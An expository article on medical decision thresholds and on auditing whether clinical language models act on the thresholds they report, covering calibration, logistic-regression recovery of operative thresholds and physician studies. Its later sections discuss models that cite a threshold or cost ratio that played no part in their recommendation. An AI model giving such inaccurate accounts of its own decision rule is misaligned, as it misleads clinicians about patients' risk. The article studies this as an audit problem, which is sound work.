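# Auditing whether clinical AI acts on the decision thresholds it reports

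## Probability thresholds in medicine and what it means to report one

In medical decision analysis, a treatment threshold is the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating have equal expected value. Above that probability, treating is the better choice. For example, a doctor may suspect that a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability for physicians, the definitive test is an arteriogram, which requires an injection of contrast agent. If the patient is allergic to contrast agents, the doctor has to decide without the test whether to start anticoagulants, drugs that prevent further clots but can cause serious bleeding. The primer reports that many physicians say they would start the drugs if the chance of an embolism were as little as 5 to 10%.

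That figure is a reported threshold, meaning the threshold that a clinician, an AI system or its documentation claims to use. The claim can be false, since a doctor who names 10% may still send home, untreated, a patient whose risk she herself puts at 20%. Her operative threshold is the one that best describes the decisions she actually makes, and finding it requires examining those decisions. Language models, which are AI systems that produce text, now raise the same problem. When a doctor asks about the patient above, a model can give a probability of embolism, a threshold for treatment and a recommendation, but nothing in the way it works forces the three to be consistent, so an audit checks whether they are.

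### The treatment threshold

This decision depends on the safety and efficacy of the treatment as well as the probability of an embolism, as *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* points out. The paper adds that some harms are very hard to quantify, such as the psychological and social harms of preventively removing both breasts of a woman whose BRCA1 mutation raises her risk of breast cancer. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule that combines probability and consequences. It applies when no further test is available, as with the allergic patient.

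The patient either has the disease or does not, and the doctor either treats or does not, which makes four possible outcomes. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how good it is. Years of life will do as the unit, or the patient's own ratings, provided that all four outcomes use the same one. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write U1 for the utility of treating a sick patient, U2 for treating a well one, U3 for leaving a sick patient untreated and U4 for leaving a well one untreated. With p as the probability of disease, the expected utilities are:

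Treating: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

Not treating: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Let B be the net benefit of treating the sick, U1 − U3, and let H be the net harm of treating the well, U4 − U2. Treating then comes out ahead by p × B − (1 − p) × H. That difference is positive, and treatment the better choice, when

p > H / (B + H)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, which is 50% if B and H are equal. Many treatments help the sick more than they harm the well, so their thresholds are lower. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* suggests that the threshold for antibiotics in community-acquired pneumonia may be under 10%. If physicians really would give anticoagulants at a 5 to 10% probability of embolism, they are acting as though the benefit to a patient with an embolism were 9 to 19 times the harm to a patient without one.

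Much of the work on AI counts costs instead of benefits. So does Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, a set of teaching notes that starts from the cost of failing to treat a sick person and the cost of treating a well one unnecessarily. These are the same quantities under other names. A missed case, or false negative, forfeits B. A false alarm, or false positive, incurs H. With C_FN and C_FP for the two costs, the threshold becomes

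C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Dividing top and bottom by C_FP gives 1 / (1 + cost ratio), where the cost ratio is how many times worse someone judges a missed case to be than a false alarm. A cost ratio of 10 gives 1/11, or about 9%. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply this conversion in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* to the decision to send a patient to an emergency department. They note that the threshold moves to 10/11 if an unnecessary visit counts ten times as much as a missed emergency.

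Ratios and thresholds correspond one to one, so a system may report either. But doubling the ratio changes the threshold less when the ratio is already high. Raising the ratio from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 50% to 33%, while raising it from 10 to 20 lowers the threshold only from about 9% to about 5%. A large error in the ratio can therefore mean an error of only a few percentage points in the threshold.

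C_FN is the part of a disease's harm that treatment would have removed, though it is easy to misread as the full harm of the disease. For a fatal disease with no effective treatment, B is close to zero, so the threshold for giving a toxic drug is very high, however severe the disease is. When a clinician or a model reports that "a missed case is ten times worse", that ratio may reflect the full harm of the disease, in which case it does not belong in the formula.

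The values of B and H come from outside the derivation, partly from medical evidence and partly from somebody's judgment of how bad one outcome is compared with another. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how much that judgment can change the threshold, using a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in patients who had already had a clot and had finished 6 or 12 months of treatment. Over the trial period, 7.1% of the patients on placebo had another clot, against 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. They set the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. For a patient who thinks a bleed is exactly as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot exceeds 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%. With the same drug and trial data, the threshold is 0.3% for a patient who thinks a clot is 22 times worse than a bleed, the far end of the range researchers have recorded.

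The same paper shows that a threshold depends on which event the probability refers to. If another clot is treated as both the "disease" and the harm that treatment prevents, it is counted twice, and the rivaroxaban figures yield a threshold of 83%. No guideline recommends anything close to that. The paper's solution is to treat the predisposition as certain, since these patients have already had one clot, and to ask how likely a recurrence must be to justify treatment. A reader can learn very little from a reported threshold of "6%" unless the system also names the event.

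### Adding a test

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extends the problem to include an imperfect test and defines two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold. Between the two, the doctor should order the test and let the result decide, because only in this range can the result move the probability far enough across the treatment threshold to outweigh the test's own harm.

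Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, restate both formulas. Let Se be the test's sensitivity, the share of sick patients who test positive, and Sp its specificity, the share of well patients who test negative. Let T be the harm of the test itself, including its cost, in the same units as B and H. Then:

Testing threshold = ((1 − Sp) × H + T) / ((1 − Sp) × H + Se × B)

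Test-treatment threshold = (Sp × H − T) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B)

Both formulas come from setting the expected values of two options equal. Compared with doing nothing, testing gains p × Se × B from the sick patients it finds, loses (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H on the well patients it flags by mistake, and loses T from the test itself. Setting the total to zero and solving for p gives the testing threshold. Compared with treating everyone, testing avoids (1 − p) × Sp × H of needless harm, loses p × (1 − Se) × B on the sick patients it misses, and again loses T. Setting that total to zero and solving for p gives the other formula.

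Suppose that B is 10 and H is 1, so that the treatment threshold is 1/11 as before. The test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its harm, T, is 0.05, a twentieth of the harm of treating a well patient. The testing threshold is (0.1 + 0.05) / (0.1 + 9), about 1.6%. The test-treatment threshold is (0.9 − 0.05) / (0.9 + 1), about 45%. If the test did no harm, the thresholds would be about 1.1% and 47%, so the test's harm narrows the range of probabilities in which testing is justified. If T exceeds about 0.73, no probability of disease justifies the test.

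A patient with a 30% chance of disease shows why an auditor needs all three thresholds. If no test is available, the doctor should treat, since 30% is well above the treatment threshold of 9%. If a test is available, the doctor should order it, because a negative result would lower the probability to about 4.5%, below the treatment threshold. A system that reports a treatment threshold of 9% and answers "test first" at 30% is therefore consistent, but it would look inconsistent to an auditor who had recorded only whether it recommended treatment.

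Emergency medicine applies Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 method to pulmonary embolism. Testing usually starts with a D-dimer blood test, and a positive result leads to a CT scan of the lung arteries. A trial protocol, *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, cites a calculation by this method that puts the testing threshold at a 1.8% probability of embolism. Below that, the scans that would follow from positive results do more harm than good. The PERC rule uses eight bedside criteria to identify patients below this threshold without a blood test. In the original study, 1.4% of the low-risk patients who met all eight had an embolism, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 3%, so the true rate may well be above the threshold.

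### Calibration

Every formula so far takes p to be the real chance of disease, but a doctor or a model supplies an elicited probability, the number given when asked. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about nine of every hundred patients to whom it assigns a 9% risk turn out to have the disease. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, called calibration the Achilles heel of predictive analytics.

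*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review of AI in joint replacement, lists four levels of calibration, from weakest to strongest. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the average observed risk, so a model can achieve it while overestimating risk for half its patients and underestimating it for the rest. Weak calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too close to the average overall. Moderate calibration is the match described above, at each level of predicted risk, and according to the review it is the level that guarantees decisions will not do harm. Strong calibration requires the match for every combination of patient characteristics.

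A model can rank patients well and still give probabilities that are too high or too low to compare with a threshold. Halving all of its probabilities would leave the order of the patients, and therefore any measure of ranking, unchanged, but could move some patients from above a threshold to below it. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, a 2026 review of tools for childhood appendicitis, warns that a poorly calibrated model can do active harm even when its ranking looks excellent.

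Bad calibration is a different fault from failing to act on a reported threshold. Suppose a model assigns a 12% risk to each of a hundred patients, of whom only 6 have the disease, and recommends treating all of them because 12% is above its reported threshold of 1/11. If treating a patient with the disease gains 10 units (B) and treating one without it loses 1 (H), the model's probabilities imply an expected gain of 32 units (12 × 10 − 88 = 32). The actual result is a loss of 34 units (6 × 10 − 94 = −34). The model followed its threshold, but its probabilities need correcting. An auditor who changed the threshold instead would hide the bad calibration and make the threshold wrong too.

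### Two kinds of clinical AI

How far a reported threshold can differ from the one a system acts on depends on the type of system. The older type is a risk score with a fixed cutoff. A statistical model turns a patient's data into a number, and ordinary software shows an alert if the number crosses the cutoff. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children* describes a recent example, which uses the light signal from a skin sensor to predict death among children admitted with suspected or confirmed infection. Its developers set the cutoff to catch at least 80% of the high-risk children.

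In such a system, the operative threshold is in the code, where anyone with access can read it. The documentation may misstate the threshold and staff may ignore the alerts, but the software applies the coded cutoff to every patient. The cutoff also implies a relative weight for missed cases and false alarms, even if nobody chose one. If the score is calibrated, a cutoff of p gives a missed case (1 − p) / p times the weight of a false alarm. A team that sets its cutoff to reach 80% sensitivity therefore also sets this ratio, whether or not it calculates it.

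A language model has no such line of code unless somebody adds one. It generates probabilities, reasons and recommendations as text in response to prompts. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and for the recommendation in separate queries, so that neither answer could influence the other. The two answers may or may not imply a consistent threshold. The model may also explain its recommendation by citing a threshold that played no part in producing it. Developers can avoid this problem by using ordinary software to apply a cutoff to the model's probability, which makes the model much more like a risk score. When the model itself makes the recommendation, only its behaviour can show what threshold it uses.

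### Three comparisons

One can check whether a reported threshold is right by comparing it with the threshold that decision analysis would set. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that asked clinicians at what probability of tuberculosis they would start treatment, and then computed a threshold from the harms of the disease and of the drugs. In a study of 242 health workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the intuitive threshold was 25%, while the computed thresholds ranged from 2.0% to 5.9%. Among 28 health workers in Rwanda, the intuitive threshold was 52.5%, and the computed thresholds ranged from 2.7% to 11.9%.

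This does not mean the clinicians were wrong. The review suggests that they weigh a death from an unjustified treatment more heavily than a death from an untreated disease, a preference the basic formula leaves out. In the Rwandan study, the computed threshold was 2.8% without cost and regret and 11.9% with them. The comparison therefore depends on which harms the analyst includes in H, and people can disagree about that in good faith. Yamin and colleagues write in the triage study that there is "no universally correct utility function". A crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic may reasonably want different trade-offs.

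Comparing the reported threshold with the operative one tests whether the clinician or system does what it says. A doctor who reports a threshold of 25% passes if she treats every patient she puts above 25% and nobody below it, whatever decision analysts think of her number. Clinicians often fail this test. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, built a version for AI around diagnosis. They asked each model for the probability of a disease and, separately, for a decision, then fitted the cost ratio that best accounted for the decisions. They also asked the model what ratio it would use. The gap between the fitted and stated ratios measures how inaccurate the model's account of itself is.

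The remaining comparison is between the operative threshold and an instructed threshold, one that a user or an institution gives the system to follow. For example, if a hospital tells a model to treat a missed emergency as five times worse than an unnecessary referral, an auditor can check whether its decision threshold moves to about 17%. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) have models decide whom to test for chronic kidney disease, using three forms of instruction that an ideally rational agent would treat as identical: act when the probability exceeds 33%, count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to take a bet at 2:1 odds. A model that shifts its decisions under one wording but not another is responding at least partly to the wording.

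Threshold adherence, the term for success in the last two comparisons, means that a system's decisions agree with the rule formed by its elicited probability and the reported or instructed threshold. Because the test compares decisions with the system's own stated probabilities, an auditor can run it without deciding how bad a missed embolism is or knowing which patients had one. Adherence is therefore much easier to check than whether a threshold is right. But a system can adhere perfectly despite a foolish threshold and poor calibration, and departing from a foolish threshold may happen to benefit patients.

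### Why a reader needs the reported threshold to be true

A recommendation to treat or wait depends on both a probability and a value judgment. A clinician who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether the probability or the value judgment led to it. The reported threshold lets her separate the two.

Suppose a system reports a benefit-to-harm ratio of 10, which implies a treatment threshold of 9%, but its decisions fit a ratio of 3, which implies a threshold of 25%. It advises against anticoagulants for a patient. The clinician, who finds a ratio of 10 reasonable, infers that the risk of an embolism is under 9% and sends the patient home, but the risk might be 24%. Her values and inference were sound, but the false report misled her about the patient's condition as well as about how the system weighs benefit against harm. By the reported ratio (B = 10, H = 1), every hundred patients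 at 15% risk whom the system leaves untreated forgo 15 × 10 − 85 = 65 units of net benefit.

A clinician also needs to know the system's threshold to judge when to disagree with its advice. A patient who fears a second clot far more than a bleed should get treatment at a lower risk than most patients. If the clinician knows that the system uses a 6% treatment threshold, she can see that its advice to wait may not suit this patient. But if the system does not act on the threshold it reports, she will adjust from the wrong starting point, whereas she would have been more cautious if it had reported none.

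A hospital should count how many emergencies the system catches and how many false alarms it raises. But judging whether a given mix of misses and false alarms is good requires deciding how the harm of a miss compares with the harm of a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues point out in the triage study that a poorly controlled model can look acceptable on such a count merely because its default trade-off happens to match the evaluator's. The same model may fail at the next hospital, which wants a different balance and has only the model's own report as evidence that it will deliver one.

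Asking the system to show its probability alongside each recommendation helps somewhat. If it gives a probability of 15%, reports a threshold of 9% and advises against treatment, the clinician can see that something is wrong, but not what threshold the system actually uses. The recommendation shows only that the threshold is above 15%, if there is a stable threshold at all. Locating it requires many decisions on patients whose probabilities cover the range.

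## Recovering the threshold behind a set of decisions

A clinician or a language model may treat one patient at 25% risk but not another at the same risk, so the auditor needs a method that can estimate the operative threshold from inconsistent decisions. The usual choice is logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to a number.

### Fitting a curve to the decisions

For each case the auditor records the elicited probability p and whether the system acted. She then converts p to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of disease are p / (1 − p), so a 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and lower probabilities have negative logits. On this scale the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 33% to 50%, which suits medicine, where doubling a small risk can matter a good deal. The model is a straight line in logits:

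logit Pr(act) = a + b × logit(p)

Regression software finds the a and b that make the observed decisions most probable. At the threshold, acting is as likely as not, so Pr(act) is 50% and the left-hand side is zero. That happens where logit(p) equals −a/b. Converting back to a probability gives

Operative threshold = 1 / (1 + e^(a/b))

Since a threshold is also 1 / (1 + cost ratio), the quantity e^(a/b) is the cost ratio that the decisions imply.

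Suppose a system reports a treatment threshold of 10%, which is a cost ratio of 9, and the auditor's fit gives a = 1.6 and b = 2. Then a/b is 0.8, the implied cost ratio is e^0.8, or about 2.2, and the operative threshold is 31%. By its reported threshold, the system should treat a patient whose risk it estimates at 20%. But the logit of 20% is −1.39, so the right-hand side is 1.6 − 2.77 = −1.17, and the fitted chance of treatment is only about 24%.

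A badly chosen set of cases can make the estimate unreliable without any warning from the software. If every patient has a probability between 40% and 90%, the regression may still return a threshold of 10% by extending the curve beyond the data. If a very consistent system treats everyone at 35% or above and nobody at 28% or below, and there are no cases in between, every threshold in the gap fits equally well and the best-fitting slope is infinite. The auditor should then report the gap or write vignettes that fall inside it.

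### What the slope adds

The slope b measures how sharply decisions change as the probability of disease rises. Doubling the odds of disease multiplies the odds of treatment by 2^b, which is 4 when b is 2 and 1.4 when b is 0.5. The table gives the chance of treatment for three hypothetical systems with the same operative threshold of 31%.

| Elicited probability | b = 10 | b = 2 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
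| 5% | under 1% | 1% | 26% |
| 10% | under 1% | 6% | 33% |
| 20% | under 1% | 24% | 43% |
| 31% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | over 99% | 83% | 60% |
| 80% | over 99% | 99% | 75% |

"It treats above 31%" is a good description of the system with a slope of 10. The system with a slope of 0.5 only tends to follow that rule. It treats a third of the patients at 10% and leaves a quarter of those at 80% untreated, so the 31% figure would mislead anyone who relied on it. As b approaches zero, −a/b can take almost any value and no longer gives a meaningful threshold. An audit that publishes the threshold without the slope is incomplete because readers can't tell how consistently the system follows the threshold.

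A shallow slope has more than one possible cause. In *Stochastic Thresholds*, Hartz, McKinney and colleagues (1986) proposed treating a threshold as a probability distribution instead of a single number. They meant this to describe either a group of physicians who have different thresholds or a single physician who is unsure of her own. The pooled data can look the same in both cases. If five doctors follow sharp rules at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, two of them treat at a risk of 25%, and a curve fitted to all their decisions rises gently even though each doctor is consistent.

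Pooling a single language model's answers will also flatten the curve if the model uses different thresholds for embolism and pneumonia, or if its threshold changes with the wording of the question. Fitting a separate curve for each disease and wording, and asking the same question several times, would show whether the model is inconsistent within one setting or between settings.

### How medicine developed the method

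Eisenberg and Hershey introduced "derived thresholds" in 1983. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn describe the method in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds* (2015). Physicians read a vignette and chose to test, to treat or to do neither, then received more information about the patient and chose again. If a doctor does nothing when she thinks the disease is 15% likely, but orders a test when new information raises her estimate to 30%, her testing threshold is somewhere between 15% and 30%. The method therefore gives a range for each physician. Researchers then summarised a group by the range of probabilities that included the most individual thresholds, but according to *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions* (1986), there was no statistical procedure for comparing these summaries.

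*A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds* (Plasencia, Alderman and colleagues, 1992) used logistic regression to relate a patient's probability of coronary artery disease after a treadmill exercise test to whether the physician diagnosed the disease as possible or definite. The data came from 127 consecutive patients at two hospitals. A quarter of physicians made the diagnosis at a probability of 24%, half at 54% and three quarters at 82%. These figures correspond to a slope of about 0.8 in the equation above, which means that diagnosis became more likely gradually as the probability rose, with no sharp cutoff. The 95% confidence interval for the halfway point was wide, from 43% to 70%. An auditor with a hundred or so cases and a similarly shallow slope should expect an interval about as wide.

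The treadmill study also found that a positive test result and cigarette smoking each made the diagnosis more likely at a given probability, even though the probability already took the test result into account. A regression can include the effect of such a feature as an extra term, c × z, where z is 1 for patients with the feature and 0 for the rest. The threshold for patients with the feature is then the inverse logit of −(a + c)/b. If c were 1 in the worked example, the operative threshold would be 31% for patients without the feature and 21% for those with it. An auditor can use the same term to check whether a system applies different thresholds to men and women.

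In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) wanted to let physicians express doubt. They showed 58 glaucoma specialists 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure, which sometimes leads to glaucoma. Without seeing a risk figure, the specialists rated how likely they were to recommend treatment on a seven-point scale from "Definitely No" to "Definitely Yes", which the researchers collapsed into no, unsure and yes. Ordinal regression fits these answers with one slope and two intercepts, one for the step from no to unsure and one for the step from unsure to yes. The threshold is the risk at which yes and no are equally likely. It is again −a/b, where a is now the average of the two intercepts and b is the slope.

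Boland and Lehmann excluded two specialists who treated everyone with eye pressure above a fixed level, then calculated a threshold for each of the other 56. The mean was a 23% risk of glaucoma within five years, but the most common values lay between 10% and 20%, close to the 15% that experts had suggested and the 10% from an earlier decision analysis. Three specialists recommended treatment for nobody, so the data gave only a lower bound for their thresholds. The researchers assigned them the midpoint between the highest risk in the set and 100%, which put all three above 50% and raised the mean.

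Ebell and colleagues instead told clinicians the probability of disease. Their website showed 200 clinicians short vignettes, each stating a probability drawn at random from a plausible range for that vignette. Randomising made the probability independent of everything else in the case, which was not possible in the treadmill study. For three of the diseases, the clinicians could rule the disease out, order tests or start treatment. The researchers fitted two logistic curves, one for the chance of not ruling the disease out and one for the chance of treating, and took the probability of disease at which each curve crossed one half. The first is the testing threshold and the second is the test-treatment threshold, which the paper calls the treatment threshold.

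For influenza, the testing threshold was 4.5% among US physicians and 32% among Swiss physicians. The test-treatment thresholds were 55% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. For acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, the testing thresholds were 3.8% in the US and 0.7% in Switzerland, and the test-treatment thresholds were 76% and 58%. It makes sense that physicians in both countries would test for a possible heart attack at very low probabilities, but the Swiss testing threshold for influenza is harder to explain. Four of the 78 Swiss physicians ruled influenza out at stated probabilities of 50% or more, and the researchers suspect that some of them disliked both alternatives, a rapid test or antiviral treatment. The 32% threshold may therefore reflect reluctance to do either more than a weighing of missed cases against false alarms.

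In that analysis, Ebell and colleagues dropped 37 of their 915 responses, about 4%, because the decision seemed inconsistent with good practice, such as ruling out pneumonia at a stated probability of 60%. Removing such answers makes the doctors' decisions look more orderly than they were. That is defensible for researchers who want a typical threshold among competent doctors, but an audit of AI should keep these answers because its purpose is to find them.

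*The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* gives some reason to think that a threshold stays about the same when the probability comes from the clinician instead of the vignette. Before clinicians saw the result of a patient's home test, their testing and test-treatment thresholds were 23.7% and 62.8%. Afterwards, using the clinicians' own estimates of the likelihood of influenza, the thresholds were 26.3% and 59.4%, even though the test result had changed the probabilities.

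Records of real care are an alternative to vignettes, which are artificial. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, examined 47,889 patients in ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals. A prediction model estimated each patient's risk of a blood clot in the veins, and medication records showed whether the patient had received a preventive drug. The fitted probability of receiving the drug reached 50% at a clot risk of 1.25%, far below the 5% that the median physician there called high risk in a survey.

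But that figure does not fit the study's other numbers. The hospitals gave the drug to 61% of patients, while only 26% had a predicted risk above 1.25%. If treatment became more likely as risk rose, fewer than half of the patients below 1.25% received it. Treating exactly half of those patients and everyone above 1.25% would bring the total to only 63%, and a smooth logistic curve cannot come close to that maximum. A logistic regression with an intercept always reproduces the overall treatment rate in the data it is fitted to, so either one of the reported numbers is wrong or they describe different sets of patients. An auditor can quickly make the same check by averaging the fitted probabilities and comparing the result with the share of patients treated.

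### When the system can also defer

Clinical AI often has a third option, which is to pass the case to a human. Yamin and colleagues, in their study of revealed preferences, handle this with a discrete-choice model, a tool that economists use to infer what people value from what they choose. Each option has an expected loss, where C_defer is the cost of deferring:

Diagnose disease: (1 − p) × C_FP

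Diagnose no disease: p × C_FN

Defer: C_defer

A perfectly consistent system would always pick the option with the smallest expected loss of the three. The model allows for lapses by making the chance of each option proportional to e^(−expected loss / β), where β measures how noisy the choices are. Software then searches for the costs that make the observed choices most probable.

These costs imply two thresholds. Deferring is better than diagnosing no disease when p exceeds C_defer / C_FN, and better than diagnosing disease when p is below 1 − C_defer / C_FP. With costs of 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed case and 0.4 for a deferral, the system should defer when p is between 8% and 60%. Those are the testing and test-treatment thresholds for a test that is never wrong and whose harm is C_defer. Human reviewers make mistakes, so C_defer must include the expected cost of those mistakes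 as well as the reviewer's time.

Without the option to defer, the model reduces to a logistic regression in which the probability of acting crosses one half at C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), the usual treatment threshold. It differs from the earlier equation only in that the log-odds of acting are linear in p rather than in its logit. Mittman and colleagues also used the plain probability. The choice makes little difference for thresholds near 50%, but it can matter for thresholds of a few percent, because the plain scale treats 1% and 3% as nearly the same risk. For these low thresholds, it is worth fitting both versions to see whether the estimated threshold changes.

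An auditor can recover only the ratios between the costs from a system's decisions. For a patient at 20%, with the costs above (1, 5 and 0.4) and β equal to 1, the system should defer, and the model predicts that it will do so 45% of the time. Multiplying all three costs by ten leaves the ratios and thresholds unchanged but raises the predicted rate of deferral to 98%. Multiplying β by ten as well returns it to 45%. Because no set of decisions can separate large costs from low noise, Yamin and colleagues fix β at 1 and report only C_FN / C_FP and C_defer / C_FP. The size of the fitted costs then reflects how consistent the decisions are, as the slope b does. A fitted false-alarm cost of 10 has no unit, and comparing it with another system's 3 shows only which system is more consistent.

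Yamin and colleagues also calculate a more readable measure of consistency, the percentage of decisions that match the best option under the fitted ratios. This percentage needs careful interpretation when a system defers on nearly every case, as some of their models did under the plainest prompt. A deferral cost close to zero will match almost all of its decisions, but the few remaining diagnoses contain very little information about how the system weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

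### Why decisions are not enough without beliefs

Decisions alone do not determine even a ratio. A system that treats many patients may have a low threshold, or it may have an ordinary threshold and assign every patient a high probability of disease. Suppose an auditor has no access to a system's own probabilities, so she uses a well-calibrated risk calculator instead and recovers a threshold of 31%. If the system's probabilities match the calculator's, 31% is correct. If the system's odds of disease are double the calculator's for every patient, its actual threshold is 47%. More data would not help her distinguish these two cases, because the system's decisions are the same in both.

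This affects the medical studies too. Boland and Lehmann took risk from a published calculator, in part because earlier research had found that physicians estimate it poorly. All the curves therefore share one scale, which makes the specialists easy to compare. But a specialist who treats at a calculated risk of 12% may be cautious about glaucoma or may believe that the risk is higher than the calculator's figure, and her threshold in that study doesn't separate the two.

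Inferring a radiologist's threshold from how often they diagnose a disease can be badly misleading, as Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) show in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*. They studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Patients were assigned to radiologists nearly at random, so each radiologist saw a similar mix. A radiologist at the 90th percentile diagnosed pneumonia in 12.3% of patients, against 8.9% at the 10th. Because patients with untreated pneumonia tend to come back, the study counted a miss whenever a patient went home without the diagnosis and returned with it within ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it, whereas a lower threshold alone would have led them to miss fewer cases.

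Differences in skill can produce that pattern, but differences in threshold alone cannot. For example, two radiologists might each see 100 patients, ten of whom have pneumonia, and both diagnose it whenever they put its probability above 13%. The more skilled one sorts her patients into ten with a 90% probability of pneumonia and ninety with about 1%, so she diagnoses ten and misses one case. The less skilled one sorts his into forty at 20% and sixty at about 3%, so he diagnoses forty and misses two cases. Their probabilities are equally well calibrated, and both always follow the same threshold. An observer who saw only their diagnosis rates would conclude that his threshold was lower.

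The 13% threshold comes from Chan and colleagues' estimate that the average radiologist treats a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. The ratio runs from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th, which gives a narrow range of probability thresholds, from about 15% down to 11%. Skill varied much more, and it explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. Chan and colleagues also conclude that less skilled radiologists choose lower thresholds, but there they mean cutoffs on how suspicious the image looks. A radiologist who knows his readings are unreliable has reason to act on fainter signs, even if he weighs the two errors exactly as his colleagues do.

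Getting this wrong leads to bad remedies. If a hospital ordered the weaker radiologist in the example to diagnose only ten patients, as his colleague does, he would have to pick ten from a group of forty that he cannot tell apart. He could expect to catch two cases and miss eight. If each miss counts as 6.71 false alarms, total harm per hundred patients would rise from about 45 to about 62. Chan and colleagues likewise find that forcing radiologists towards a uniform diagnosis rate may leave patients worse off, and that improving radiologists' accuracy brings much larger gains.

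Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, set out a simple model that separates skill from the cutoff. It needs two numbers for each doctor, the share of sick patients she treats and the share of well patients she treats. The doctor receives a signal that averages 1 for sick patients and −1 for well ones, with random noise that shrinks as her skill γ grows, and she treats when the signal exceeds her cutoff τ. Write z_S and z_W for the two shares after converting each to a z-score, its position on the standard normal curve. Solving the model's two equations gives

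γ = (z_S − z_W) / 2

τ = −(z_S + z_W) / (2γ)

A doctor who treats 90% of the sick and 10% of the well has a skill of 1.28 and a cutoff of 0. If she instead treated 50% of the well, her skill would be 0.64 and her cutoff −1. Currie and colleagues also show that the cutoff a doctor ought to choose depends on her skill, the stakes, and how common she believes the disease is among her patients. So even an accurate estimate of the cutoff, τ, is not enough to determine a cost ratio.

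With a language model, an auditor can ask for the probability directly, in a separate query on the same case. If the answer is the belief behind the decision, differences in skill don't affect the fitted threshold. The two imaginary radiologists would produce different probabilities but identical fitted thresholds. Separate tests are needed to show whether a model's stated probability drives its decision. Yamin and colleagues did check how far errors in the stated probability would distort their cost ratios. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median ratio by at most 2.5%. Averaging five separate probability answers instead of using one changed the ratios by less than 2%.

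Those checks deal with random error, which largely cancels out over many cases, unlike a constant bias. If a model always acted on twice the odds it stated, the regression would estimate an actual threshold of 31% as 18%, and the implied cost ratio would double from 2.2 to 4.5. Adding noise or repeating the question would not change that error.

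## How clinicians' decisions depart from their stated thresholds

Doctors seldom record a treatment threshold, so researchers must ask for one before they can check whether doctors follow it. Some ask how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary treatment and convert the answer into a threshold. Others ask for the threshold itself, or which facts about a patient affect the decision. The researchers then compare the answer with the doctor's decisions or, in the tuberculosis studies, with other answers from the same doctor.

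### Decisions about embolism and leukaemia

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 physicians six vignettes in a web survey. Three described a possible pulmonary embolism, which 38 of the physicians had treated. The other three described a possible relapse of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer that only 16 had treated. No further test was available. For each disease, the ratio of benefit to harm was moderate in the first vignette, low in another (so the treatment threshold was high) and high in the remaining one (so the threshold was low). The probability of embolism was 50% in all three embolism vignettes, so only the benefits and harms of treatment differed between them.

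The physicians also marked on two sliding scales how much they would regret withholding a treatment that would have helped and giving one that was unnecessary. The ratio of the two marks is a report of how the physician weighs the two errors, and it implies a threshold for each physician in each vignette.

| Vignette | Would treat (of 41) | Median threshold from own ratios | Decisions matching own threshold (of 41) |
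|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, low threshold | 41 | 16% | 37 |
| Embolism, moderate | 40 | 24% | 38 |
| Embolism, high threshold | 16 | 51% | 31 |
| Leukaemia, low threshold | 36 | 34% | 23 |
| Leukaemia, moderate | 27 | 50% | 33 |
| Leukaemia, high threshold | 8 | 67% | 25 |

Fewer physicians treated as the harms grew relative to the benefits, as a threshold rule predicts. Over all six vignettes, 187 of 246 decisions (76%) matched the physician's own threshold. But matches are weak evidence that physicians follow their thresholds when nearly everyone treats and nearly everyone's threshold favours treatment. The high-threshold embolism vignette is a harder test, because about half the physicians had thresholds above 50% and half below. Decisions unrelated to the thresholds would have matched about half the time, and 31 of the 41 matched. The other ten physicians made decisions that contradicted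 the weights they had given for the same patient.

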